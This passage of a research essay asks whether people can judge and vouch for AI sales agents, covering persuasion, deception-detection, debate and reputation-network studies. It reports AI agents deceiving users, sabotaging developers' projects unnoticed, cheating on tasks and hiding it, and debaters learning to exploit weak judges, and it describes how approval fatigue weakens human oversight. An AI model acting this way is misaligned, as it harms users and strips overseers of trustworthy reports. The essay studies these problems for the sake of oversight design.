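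Liu and colleagues suspect that confident wording explains part of Claude's advantage. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used them more won more agreement. But DeepSeek used them even more often and was less persuasive than Claude. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI systems used fewer such words than people but were still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a short quiz chat, but it may not be the main reason AI persuades.

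### Outdoing expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations with members of the British public, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for various groups of human persuaders.

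The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The debaters improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

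The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Because the limit changed speed and length together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims persuade. Each claim might add something, one of many might suit the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

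The most troubling result for premise 4 is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Judges in the lie-detection research took a lack of detail as a sign of lying, but a model that can produce 37 claims in one conversation can always supply detail.

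The experiments also found effects on behaviour. Professional fundraisers who talked with people by text raised donations to Save the Children by an average of 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Such fading would do little to protect the clinic, because its mistaken belief would only have to last until it sent the $900.

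These experiments mainly measured how far people changed their opinions or how much they gave, and all used paid volunteers who talked to a stranger. A person deciding whether to vouch for a seller has more time and is answering a different question. But the experiments do show that a model can make a convincing case on demand, more cheaply than a skilled person can.

### Gullibility and vigilance

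The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six co-authors argued in 2010 that people do not simply believe whatever they read, because communication would not have lasted if listeners had no protection against being misled. They use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people check the source of a message and its content, for example by comparing it with what they already believe. Hugo Mercier, one of the six, extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He holds that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than people suppose, and that people more often reject good information than accept bad.

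Vigilance explains several of the results above. Most quiz takers rejected the wrong answers that Claude argued for, and those who caught it arguing for one trusted it less afterwards. In Ye and colleagues' review, statements marked as false lost credibility when people saw them again. Some studies also found that repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Unkelbach's participants stopped treating ease of processing as a sign of truth when they learned from experience that it wasn't one.

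The idea that people are gullible better explains why repetition makes both true and false statements more believable, why length raises confidence without improving judgment, and why people don't notice inaccurate claims about policy. In these cases, readers had little to check the claims against. Trivia researchers choose statements whose truth people are unlikely to know, and few people can verify 37 claims about policy during a chat.

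The two views are therefore compatible. People resist false claims when they have relevant knowledge or have caught the source making false claims before. Otherwise they judge a claim by features such as how coherent, detailed and easy to process it is. The pharmacist would probably notice if a selling agent gave the wrong safety standard for medical gloves, but her knowledge would not protect her from a fluent, detailed and false account of its warehouse stock, however vigilant she was.

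Learning from a source's past errors also requires recognising the source. The quiz takers knew they were talking to the same partner throughout. A seller whose agent has been caught lying can register another under a new name, and the next buyer will have no reason to suspect it.

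## How well people judge AI agents

People tell strangers' lies from truths with a d′ of only about 0.2, so they have little skill to carry over to AI agents under premise 3. Judging an agent could be harder than judging a person because an agent gives off fewer signs, or easier because it may deceive clumsily or leave better records.

### What a judge can still observe

An AI sales agent has no face unless its owner gives it one, and it doesn't tremble or stumble over its words for fear of prison. The lack of these cues should make little difference to people's accuracy, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judge honesty about as well from transcripts as from recordings.

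Levine's explanation of lie detection suggests a larger loss. If people beat chance only because a few transparent liars give themselves away, and no agent is a transparent liar, then people will do no better than chance at judging agents (a d′ of zero). Some agents may give themselves away, for example by contradicting their previous message, but a swindler can test an agent and fix such faults before any buyer deals with it.

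A judge can still check what an agent claims, whether its claims are consistent, and what the records show. Outside evidence, such as news of a port strike or a courier's scan, is as useful for checking an agent as for checking a person. Consistency may be weaker evidence of honesty in an agent, because an agent that can reread the whole conversation can repeat a false stock figure exactly, while a human liar has to remember what he said.

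These checks help only if people think to make them. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies truth-default theory to AI, beginning with students who used references a model had invented. He considers fact-checking the best way to find out whether something is true, but argues that people need a trigger before they consider it. An agent that writes fluently and finishes its tasks provides few triggers.

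### Noticing a deceptive agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when their own agent is deceiving them. They gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or preparing a medical report with an agent's help. Each person did three tasks, and the researchers had turned the agent against its user in all of them. Afterwards they asked whether the person had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

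When people saw only a general disclaimer at the start, they noticed deception at a rate of 8.6 per cent. The paper's abstract calls this a share of participants, but its other figures fit only if it is a share of tasks, about 47 of 549. Across all versions of the experiment, 85 of the 303 people noticed at least one deception. Fewer people understood a deception than noticed one, and with the disclaimer alone only 2.7 per cent correctly described what was wrong.

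People missed most of the deceptions, but these figures don't show whether they were bad at telling deceptive agents from honest ones or hardly ever suspected any agent. Every task contained a deception, so the study has a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If people would also have reported something odd in 8.6 per cent of tasks with an honest agent, their d′ was zero. If they would have done so in only 1 per cent, it was about 0.96, far better than people do with human liars.

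Warnings helped, which suggests that people missed deceptions partly because they weren't suspicious. They noticed 20 per cent of the deceptions when a reminder appeared beside each of the agent's replies, and 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them whenever the output was suspicious. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised the detection rate from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in a travel task that required comparing many details. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the exact figures are uncertain.

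Many people who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the deception trusted the system more afterward, and some said the alerts made them feel safe. Someone might likewise vouch for an agent because its many security notices made them feel safe.

Neither confidence nor expertise predicted who noticed deception. Three-quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but confident people noticed no more than others. Technical professionals noticed 6.8 per cent of deceptions and everyone else 9.6 per cent, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Participants who gave the agent's output a low rating for consistency with their expectations noticed 24.3 per cent of deceptions, compared with 6.9 per cent for the rest. Some of them may have given the low rating because they had already noticed the deception.

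In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers each worked for about five hours with an agent built on one of four frontier models, and 94 per cent failed to detect that it was sabotaging their project.

The people in Li and colleagues' study were busy with a task and relied on an agent that was supposed to be theirs. A pharmacist deciding whether to endorse a stranger's agent would already be thinking about whether it was honest, so the groups that received reminders or alerts are a better guide to how well she would do. Those groups still missed at least three-quarters of the deceptions.

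### Beating deceptive models at a game

People did much better in *So Long Sucker*, a four-player board game from 1950 in which players need allies to survive but must betray them to win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports on 605 online games in which one person faced three AI models. The people won 88.4 per cent of them, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all four players were equally good. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7 per cent of its games against people, though it had won 70 per cent of the longest games against other models, often by persuading them to deposit their chips in an "alliance bank" that it later closed.

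The project's data suggest that people won because the models attacked one another, although its website concludes that AI deception works on AI and not yet on humans. When a model captured a pile and could eliminate another player's piece, it targeted another model 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if it had chosen at random among three surviving opponents, two of them models. The website itself credits "not superior deception detection, but basic divide-and-conquer". The people could wait while the models weakened one another, and could win that way without reading any messages.

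Unlike buyers, the players also know from the rules that every ally must eventually turn traitor, so they have no reason to believe a promise by default. The clinic's owner deals mostly with honest suppliers and would lose good offers if she assumed each one would eventually betray her.

Another problem is that people completed only about 10 per cent of the sessions they opened, and some may have left when their position looked bad. According to the website, sore losers don't explain the abandoned games, because the human had been eliminated in just 0.7 per cent of them. But 98 per cent of the abandoned games ended before anyone had been eliminated.

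In the game Werewolf, hidden "werewolves" win by avoiding detection, so the result depends more directly on spotting deceivers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a system based on GPT-4 played with a mix of people and AI agents. As a werewolf, it won as often as human players did. This suggests that people have no special ability to detect deception by machines, although the AI agents in the game may have helped the system win.

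### One agent or two

A voucher usually assesses one agent at a time, while an arbiter hears from agents that disagree. AI safety researchers have studied the arbiter's position because they hope to use it to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it before deciding. A pharmacist who questions a selling agent is judging a consultancy, and the clinic's owner is judging a debate when the price-comparison agent reports missed deliveries and the selling agent denies them.

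In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied both arrangements with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only encouraged exploratory research. About half of the judges held a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

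Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. In the debate condition, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers also combined judges' answers into group votes, either counting each vote equally or giving more weight to confident judges.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
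|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. The group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left more room to improve. It finished about nine percentage points above the consultancy group, but with groups this small, that gap could be due to chance. Judges who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic got 58.4 per cent right, which is not reliably better than guessing.

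Of the judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61.3 per cent of all judges in the same data. An arbiter could therefore act on the verdicts she is confident in and look for more evidence on the rest.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges could question the AI advisers, both versions of GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Among the sceptics, the two arrangements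 did not differ reliably.

One persuasive adviser can do harm even when people follow good advice more often than bad, as the consultancy results show. Consultants arguing for the right answer corrected the judge in 62 of the 83 sessions where the judge started out wrong (74.7 per cent), but those arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge in 71 of the 140 sessions where the judge started out right (50.7 per cent). A pharmacist who already judges most sellers correctly has more to lose than to gain from talking to an agent that may be arguing for either side.

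Consultancy also made people's confidence less accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always answered "50 per cent" would have scored 0.25.

### Why an opponent helps

In a consultancy, the judge has to find the flaw in an argument alone, while in a debate the opponent has a reason to find it and point it out, so the judge only has to recognise it. Suppose the selling agent tells the clinic's owner that all its deliveries last month arrived. She might not think to ask about cancelled orders, but a competing agent could mention that the seller cancels late orders so that they never count as missed. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one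 convincingly.

Having agents argue opposing sides can also reduce how much fluency and length sway people's judgment. When both debaters are copies of one model with the same word limit, neither can gain much advantage from fluency or length. Real disputes may lack this balance, because a rich seller can afford a more persuasive agent than its critic can.

An opponent is most useful when it knows something the judge does not. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments that support this. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement and found that debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker models judge correctly. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy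 further. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text that same year, debate did not consistently beat having the judge, a weaker model, answer directly.

### When both debaters mislead

In debate experiments, researchers normally assign one debater the true answer, but nobody does this in a market. A seller may have missed five deliveries while the price-comparison agent reports two and the selling agent reports none. The owner can then choose the more accurate report and still be badly wrong. If both agents rely on the same false stock list, neither can correct the other.

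Collusion is a more serious danger. A swindler could register both a selling agent and a critic, and have the critic raise a weak complaint that the selling agent can easily refute. The owner would think she had heard both sides and might trust the seller more than if nobody had complained. Requiring proof that different people control the two agents would make this harder, though two people could still conspire.

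Even real opponents may exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of informing her. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors. This matters most when developers train models to win debates, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. In one 2026 experiment, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited flaws in their training signal less than models trained with a standard method that used AI feedback. The human experiments described here used models that were not trained to exploit those particular judges, so they may make debate look safer than it would be against a debater determined to cheat.

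### Juries

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If each judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time, a majority of three will be right about 61 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 64 per cent. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each is right 41.3 per cent of the time, a majority of three will be right only about 37 per cent of the time.

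Voting produced the highest scores in Carro and colleagues' human experiments, but it probably explains only part of those scores. The researchers created the votes afterwards by combining judges' individual answers. On their own, the judges had been right about 61 per cent of the time. Equal votes raised this by about one percentage point, and weighted votes raised it by about four. A simple majority of three fully independent judges with the same accuracy would have raised it by about five. The smaller gain suggests that many judges fell for the same misleading arguments.

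Discussion did not help. In one set of groups, 63.0 per cent of people were right after reading a debate, and 62.2 per cent were right after discussing it with each other. When people discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance. An arbiter who wants other opinions would do better to collect and tally them separately than to have the group discuss the question.

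### Models in the judge's seat

If people find it hard to judge agents, another model might judge them instead. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved models' judgments less reliably than people's. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

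These results measure improvement, but most of the models were far more accurate than the people. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was more than 20 points ahead of people who had judged debates on the same topics. The models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, which would not help them decide whether a particular seller missed two deliveries last month. In Rahman and colleagues' study, model judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for models without a persona.

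Models can also be too trusting. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments of whether messages were honest. People judged 59 to 64 per cent of the messages honest, while models judged 67 to 99 per cent honest. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that several later models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, still recognised truths well and lies poorly. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, but anyone who wants to use a model to screen sellers should first measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

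A panel of model judges needs variety. Carro and colleagues gave model judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels of three. When all three judges were the same model, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 18.7 per cent of the time and a wrong one 25.8 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right, so a clinic that consulted three copies would get much less than three independent opinions.

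### People rating AI-written notes

People on the social network X already choose among statements by AI systems every day. Its Community Notes programme lets users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who normally disagree with one another find it helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to get a note published. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes as well, while only people would rate them.

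X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, reports that AI writers have since helped raise the daily number of publicly shown notes by 86 per cent. In June 2026, the programme's own AI system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters approved for public display. Among posts with an approved note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI writers and 30 per cent had notes only from people.

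Raters seem to like AI-written notes for sensible reasons. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and analysed 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, even though each was labelled as AI-written. Raters more often described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced. The advantage shrank among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right.

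Approval rates alone can mislead, because they also depend on timing. In Li and Bakker's experiment, 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human notes were shown publicly. The AI notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When the researchers counted only raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that 14.1 per cent of AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human notes earned a "helpful" verdict.

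The raters have better conditions than the pharmacist. They assess a short claim with a link they can open, and no single person's opinion decides the result. They only have to judge whether one note is helpful, not whether the AI writer is honest in general. But their attention is limited, and more than half of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer than the ten ratings a note effectively needs for approval.

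None of these figures measures whether the notes are true. The programme's AI system uses a model trained on what raters previously found helpful. It discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval and deletes notes whose early ratings are poor. If raters sometimes mistake a convincing note for a correct one, this process will favour convincing notes, as training on human approval does. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 per cent of the COVID-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers. The system has one safeguard that relies on evidence instead of approval. When a note says a picture or video has been taken out of context, a filter checks that the cited source contains the same picture or video.

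## What one endorsement is worth, and how errors spread through a network

Premise 5 requires human judgment to stay accurate when one person judges many agents and when others pass the verdict on. Nobody has measured how much a stranger can learn from a single endorsement of an AI agent, but arithmetic gives an estimate if people judge agents as they judge people. In the lie-detection experiments, people caught 47 per cent of lies and recognised 61 per cent of truths. The calculations below apply those rates to bad and good agents respectively, so they are illustrations, not experimental results.

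### The value of one vouch

Suppose 5 in 100 selling agents are bad, meaning that they would take the clinic's $900 and deliver nothing. At the average rates, the pharmacist would endorse 53 per cent of the bad agents and 61 per cent of the good ones. The chance that an agent she endorses is bad is then:

P(bad | endorsed) = (0.05 × 0.53) / (0.05 × 0.53 + 0.95 × 0.61) ≈ 0.044

Her endorsement lowers the risk from 5 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and her refusal would raise it to 6.0 per cent. On a $900 order, the endorsement reduces the clinic's average loss from $45 to about $39.

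Such a small change would rarely affect what the clinic does. Suppose its regular supplier charges more for the same gloves, and the clinic would have to buy from that supplier if the new seller defrauded it. The new seller's offer is worth taking when the price difference is at least $41 if the pharmacist endorses the seller, or at least $57 if she refuses. Her opinion changes the decision only when the difference falls between those amounts.

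A stricter pharmacist would do slightly better. If she were so strict that she endorsed only one honest seller in ten, and her d′ were still 0.2, she would also endorse about 7 per cent of the bad sellers, and the risk after her endorsement would be 3.5 per cent. A more skilled judge, who caught 60 per cent of bad sellers and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of good ones, would reduce the risk further, to 2.9 per cent.

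Endorsements are worth even less when the seller chooses which ones to show. A swindler who asks 20 people to vouch for him will get 10 or 11 endorsements on average, and an honest seller will get about 12, so either can put five on a listing. Unless the listing also shows who refused, the clinic learns almost nothing from those five.

### Which model runs the agent

Knowing which model an agent uses can change the estimate far more. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without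 reporting it.

The table shows cheating rates for six models. The last column shows the result of applying one endorsement at the average human rates, assuming each model's cheating rate is the chance that a selling agent built on it would cheat the clinic.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Risk after one endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
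| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 59.5% |

On these figures, an unendorsed agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra is much safer than an endorsed agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash. About 38 people would have to endorse the Gemini agent independently, with none refusing, to bring its risk down to that of the unendorsed Astra agent.

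The true rates for a market could be very different. Gray Swan's scenarios measure whether an agent takes improper shortcuts, not whether its principal is honest, and a dishonest principal can give fraudulent instructions to a model that rarely cheats on its own. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated rate is 4.1 per cent, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the test can't clearly separate it from Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

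Other tests have found smaller differences between models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs in cybersecurity tests. Even the gap between the lowest and highest rates is worth nearly five independent endorsements.

The clinic can use such figures only if it knows which model it is dealing with. A seller can lie about that, so the clinic would need confirmation from secure hardware or the company that runs the model, which would not require judging the seller's character.

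### Asking more people

If one opinion contains little information, a platform could collect many and average them. Each judge's impression of an agent combines a faint signal with a lot of error. When the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and d′ grows with the square root of the number of judges, n:

pooled d′ = d′ × √n

The average rates give a d′ of 0.204, so reaching a d′ of 2 would take about 96 judges. If that panel still approved 61 per cent of good agents, the risk after approval would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. This assumes that the judges report how strong their impressions are. If they only vote yes or no, the panel would need about 150 judges.

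Judges who share a source of error cannot cancel it out. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the formula becomes:

pooled d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As n grows, this approaches d′/√ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 0.37, however many people take part.

| Judges | Pooled d′, independent errors | Pooled d′, errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
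| 5 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 96 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.45 | 0.37 |

A crowd of any size would then be worth fewer than four independent judges. Even the approval of a very large crowd would lower a 5 per cent risk only to about 3.8 per cent.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect some correlation. People tend to agree about which strangers seem honest, even when those strangers are dishonest. A selling agent can also send every judge the same fluent account of its warehouse, and a false stock list would mislead them all in the same direction. When researchers combined people's verdicts on AI debates, voting helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

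Pooling works better when the judges have different information. Five buyers who each received a delivery know about five separate events, whereas asking 100 people who read the same listing adds little to asking five.

### Approving too many requests

One person who judges many agents has limited attention. The best current evidence of how this affects their judgment comes from coding agents, many of which ask a person for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

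In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, people caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, according to the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

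Suppose 5 per cent of commands are dangerous, and people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. Then 4.5 per cent of approved commands are dangerous. After 50 prompts, people approve 95 per cent of dangerous commands, and the share rises to 4.9 per cent, so we learn almost nothing from an approval. This estimate is rough because the 97 per cent comes from ordinary use, while the approval rates for dangerous commands come from a test.

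A program that screened the same commands blocked 89 per cent of them, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was explaining why it had made such a program the default. The 89 per cent is only a hit rate, which is not enough to judge the program's skill.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. But developers may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous one. Still, a pharmacist who assesses one seller a month is better placed to judge trustworthiness than an employee who must approve 200 agents in a morning.

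### Passing trust along

A network can use endorsements from people the buyer has never met. The best-known method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it in the early 2000s for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were offering fake or damaged files. The same mathematics can apply to agents that rate other agents.

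Each agent first rates the others from its own experience. For each one, it subtracts the number of unsatisfactory dealings from the number of satisfactory ones, treating any negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the sum of the results, so that its ratings add up to 1. If the clinic's agent has results of nine for one seller and three for another, it rates them 0.75 and 0.25.

The algorithm then passes trust along these ratings, giving more weight to the opinions of agents that others trust. To stop groups of cheats from inflating each other's scores, it also returns part of the trust in each round to a few chosen agents, called seeds. It repeats the process until the scores settle:

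t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here, t is the list of final trust scores, which add up to 1, and C is the table of ratings. The superscript T means the algorithm reads the table by who receives a rating instead of who gives it. The list p divides trust among the seeds, and a is the share of trust that returns to them each round. Kamvar and colleagues compare the process to a person who wanders through the network, usually following a rating to the next agent but sometimes jumping back to a seed. An agent's score is the share of time the person spends at that agent.

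People can anchor such a system by being seeds or by choosing them. Kamvar and colleagues call the seeds essential and warn that none should belong to a malicious group. They suggest using very few seeds, such as the network's designers, and leave other ways of choosing them to later research.

The consequences of a mistake follow from the formula. Suppose a group of bad agents gives all its ratings to its own members. Let b be the group's share of all trust, q its share of the seeds' trust, and e the share of honest agents' trust that leaks to it through mistaken ratings. In each round, the group receives aq from the seeds. Of the trust that follows ratings, it keeps everything its members already had and gains the fraction e of what honest agents had:

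b = aq + (1 − a)(b + e(1 − b))

Solving for b gives:

b = ((1 − a)e + aq) / (a + (1 − a)e)

If a is 0.2 and both q and e are 5 per cent, the bad group's share of the network's trust, b, is about 21 per cent. This share is much larger than the error rates because honest agents pass trust to outsiders and the bad group doesn't. Trust that enters the group by mistake therefore stays there until it returns to the seeds.

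Even with perfect seeds (q = 0), the group would still hold about 17 per cent of the trust if e stayed at 5 per cent. Returning more trust to the seeds by setting a to 0.5 would cut the group's share to less than 10 per cent at the original error rates. But good sellers far from the seeds would then get little trust as well.

Ordinary human judgment would barely improve these figures. Suppose 5 per cent of agents are bad, and people choose the seeds and ratings with the average accuracy rates from the lie-detection experiments. About 4.4 per cent of their endorsements would go to bad agents, compared with 5 per cent if they chose at random. The bad group's share of trust would fall from 21 per cent to 19 per cent.

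In simulations, EigenTrust reduced the number of fake downloads even when up to 70 per cent of users belonged to a malicious group. But users of a file-sharing network rate files they have already received, and can often tell whether a file works, so they may make far fewer mistakes than someone judging a stranger's character.

EigenTrust also assumes that people who provide authentic files are likely to rate others honestly. Even if that is true, an honest rater may be a poor judge. The pharmacist could fill every order correctly and still endorse a swindler, and the system would give her opinion extra weight because of her deliveries.

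### Fake identities and real anchors

In a system that only counts endorsements, a swindler can win by inventing endorsers, which is called a Sybil attack. EigenTrust with well-chosen seeds resists this because the formula for b doesn't include the size of the bad group. If the swindler adds a thousand accounts but gains no more trust from honest agents or seeds, he only divides the same total among more accounts.

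The protection depends on the trusted seeds. Suppose a network has none and instead returns trust equally to every account. If 100 accounts are honest and 900 are fake, q is 90 per cent. With a at 0.2 and e at 5 per cent, the fake accounts would hold about 92 per cent of the trust. Limiting each person to one account would prevent this without asking anyone to judge character.

That limit works only while each credential stays with its owner. In May 2023, TechCrunch reported a black market in China for World IDs. Buyers could pay as little as $30 for credentials that people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya had obtained by having their irises scanned. The scan showed that a unique person had enrolled, but not that the same person still controlled the credential.

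At that price, 50 credentials would cost a swindler $1,500. In a network that returned trust equally to 100 honest people and his 50 purchased identities, his group would hold about 44 per cent of the trust. Requiring a fresh face scan for each use would make resale harder, but the person renting out a credential could supply each scan for a fee. AgentKit would then correctly report that a unique human had authorised the swindler's agent.

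Renting also weakens accountability. If the platform suspends the credential after a fraud, the person in Cambodia loses access and the swindler rents another one.

### When one path is enough

EigenTrust reduces the effect of one mistaken endorsement by combining it with many others. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) instead proposes letting agents on the Ethereum blockchain be admitted through a single chain of endorsements. The proposal, still under review, identifies agents by Ethereum Name Service names, such as alice.eth.

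Whoever runs a joint task chooses a gatekeeper. To join, an agent presents a path of endorsements from the gatekeeper to itself. For example, the gatekeeper endorses the pharmacist's agent, which endorses a wholesaler's agent, which endorses the seller. The software checks that every endorsement on the path is strong enough. By default, a path can have up to five endorsements, and each needs only the "Marginal" level, which means that the endorsed agent is generally trustworthy.

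The higher level, "Full", means that an agent's judgment is as good as one's own verification, which is a much stronger claim than that the agent is trustworthy. But under the default settings, an agent with only a Marginal endorsement can pass trust on to others. The older OpenPGP system, from which Bryan takes the levels, requires several marginal signatures or one full signature before it treats a key as valid. *ERC-8107* doesn't combine endorsements in this way.

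Suppose 5 per cent of honest agents' endorsements go to bad agents, and bad agents endorse only each other. A randomly chosen path of five endorsements would end at a bad agent about 23 per cent of the time. But a swindler can choose which path to use. If the gatekeeper endorses ten agents and each of those endorses ten more, there are 110 endorsements. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one went to a bad agent is over 99 per cent. That agent can then endorse as many confederates as it likes, giving them valid paths too.

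With the same 5 per cent error rate, a bad group therefore gets about a fifth of the trust under EigenTrust and is almost certain to be admitted under *ERC-8107*. The comparison is not exact, because a share of trust differs from permission to join, and because a gatekeeper can demand shorter paths or Full endorsements. The gatekeeper can also require every path to pass through a named anchor, such as an auditor. This would limit what invented endorsers could achieve, but would make admission depend heavily on how well the auditor judges others.

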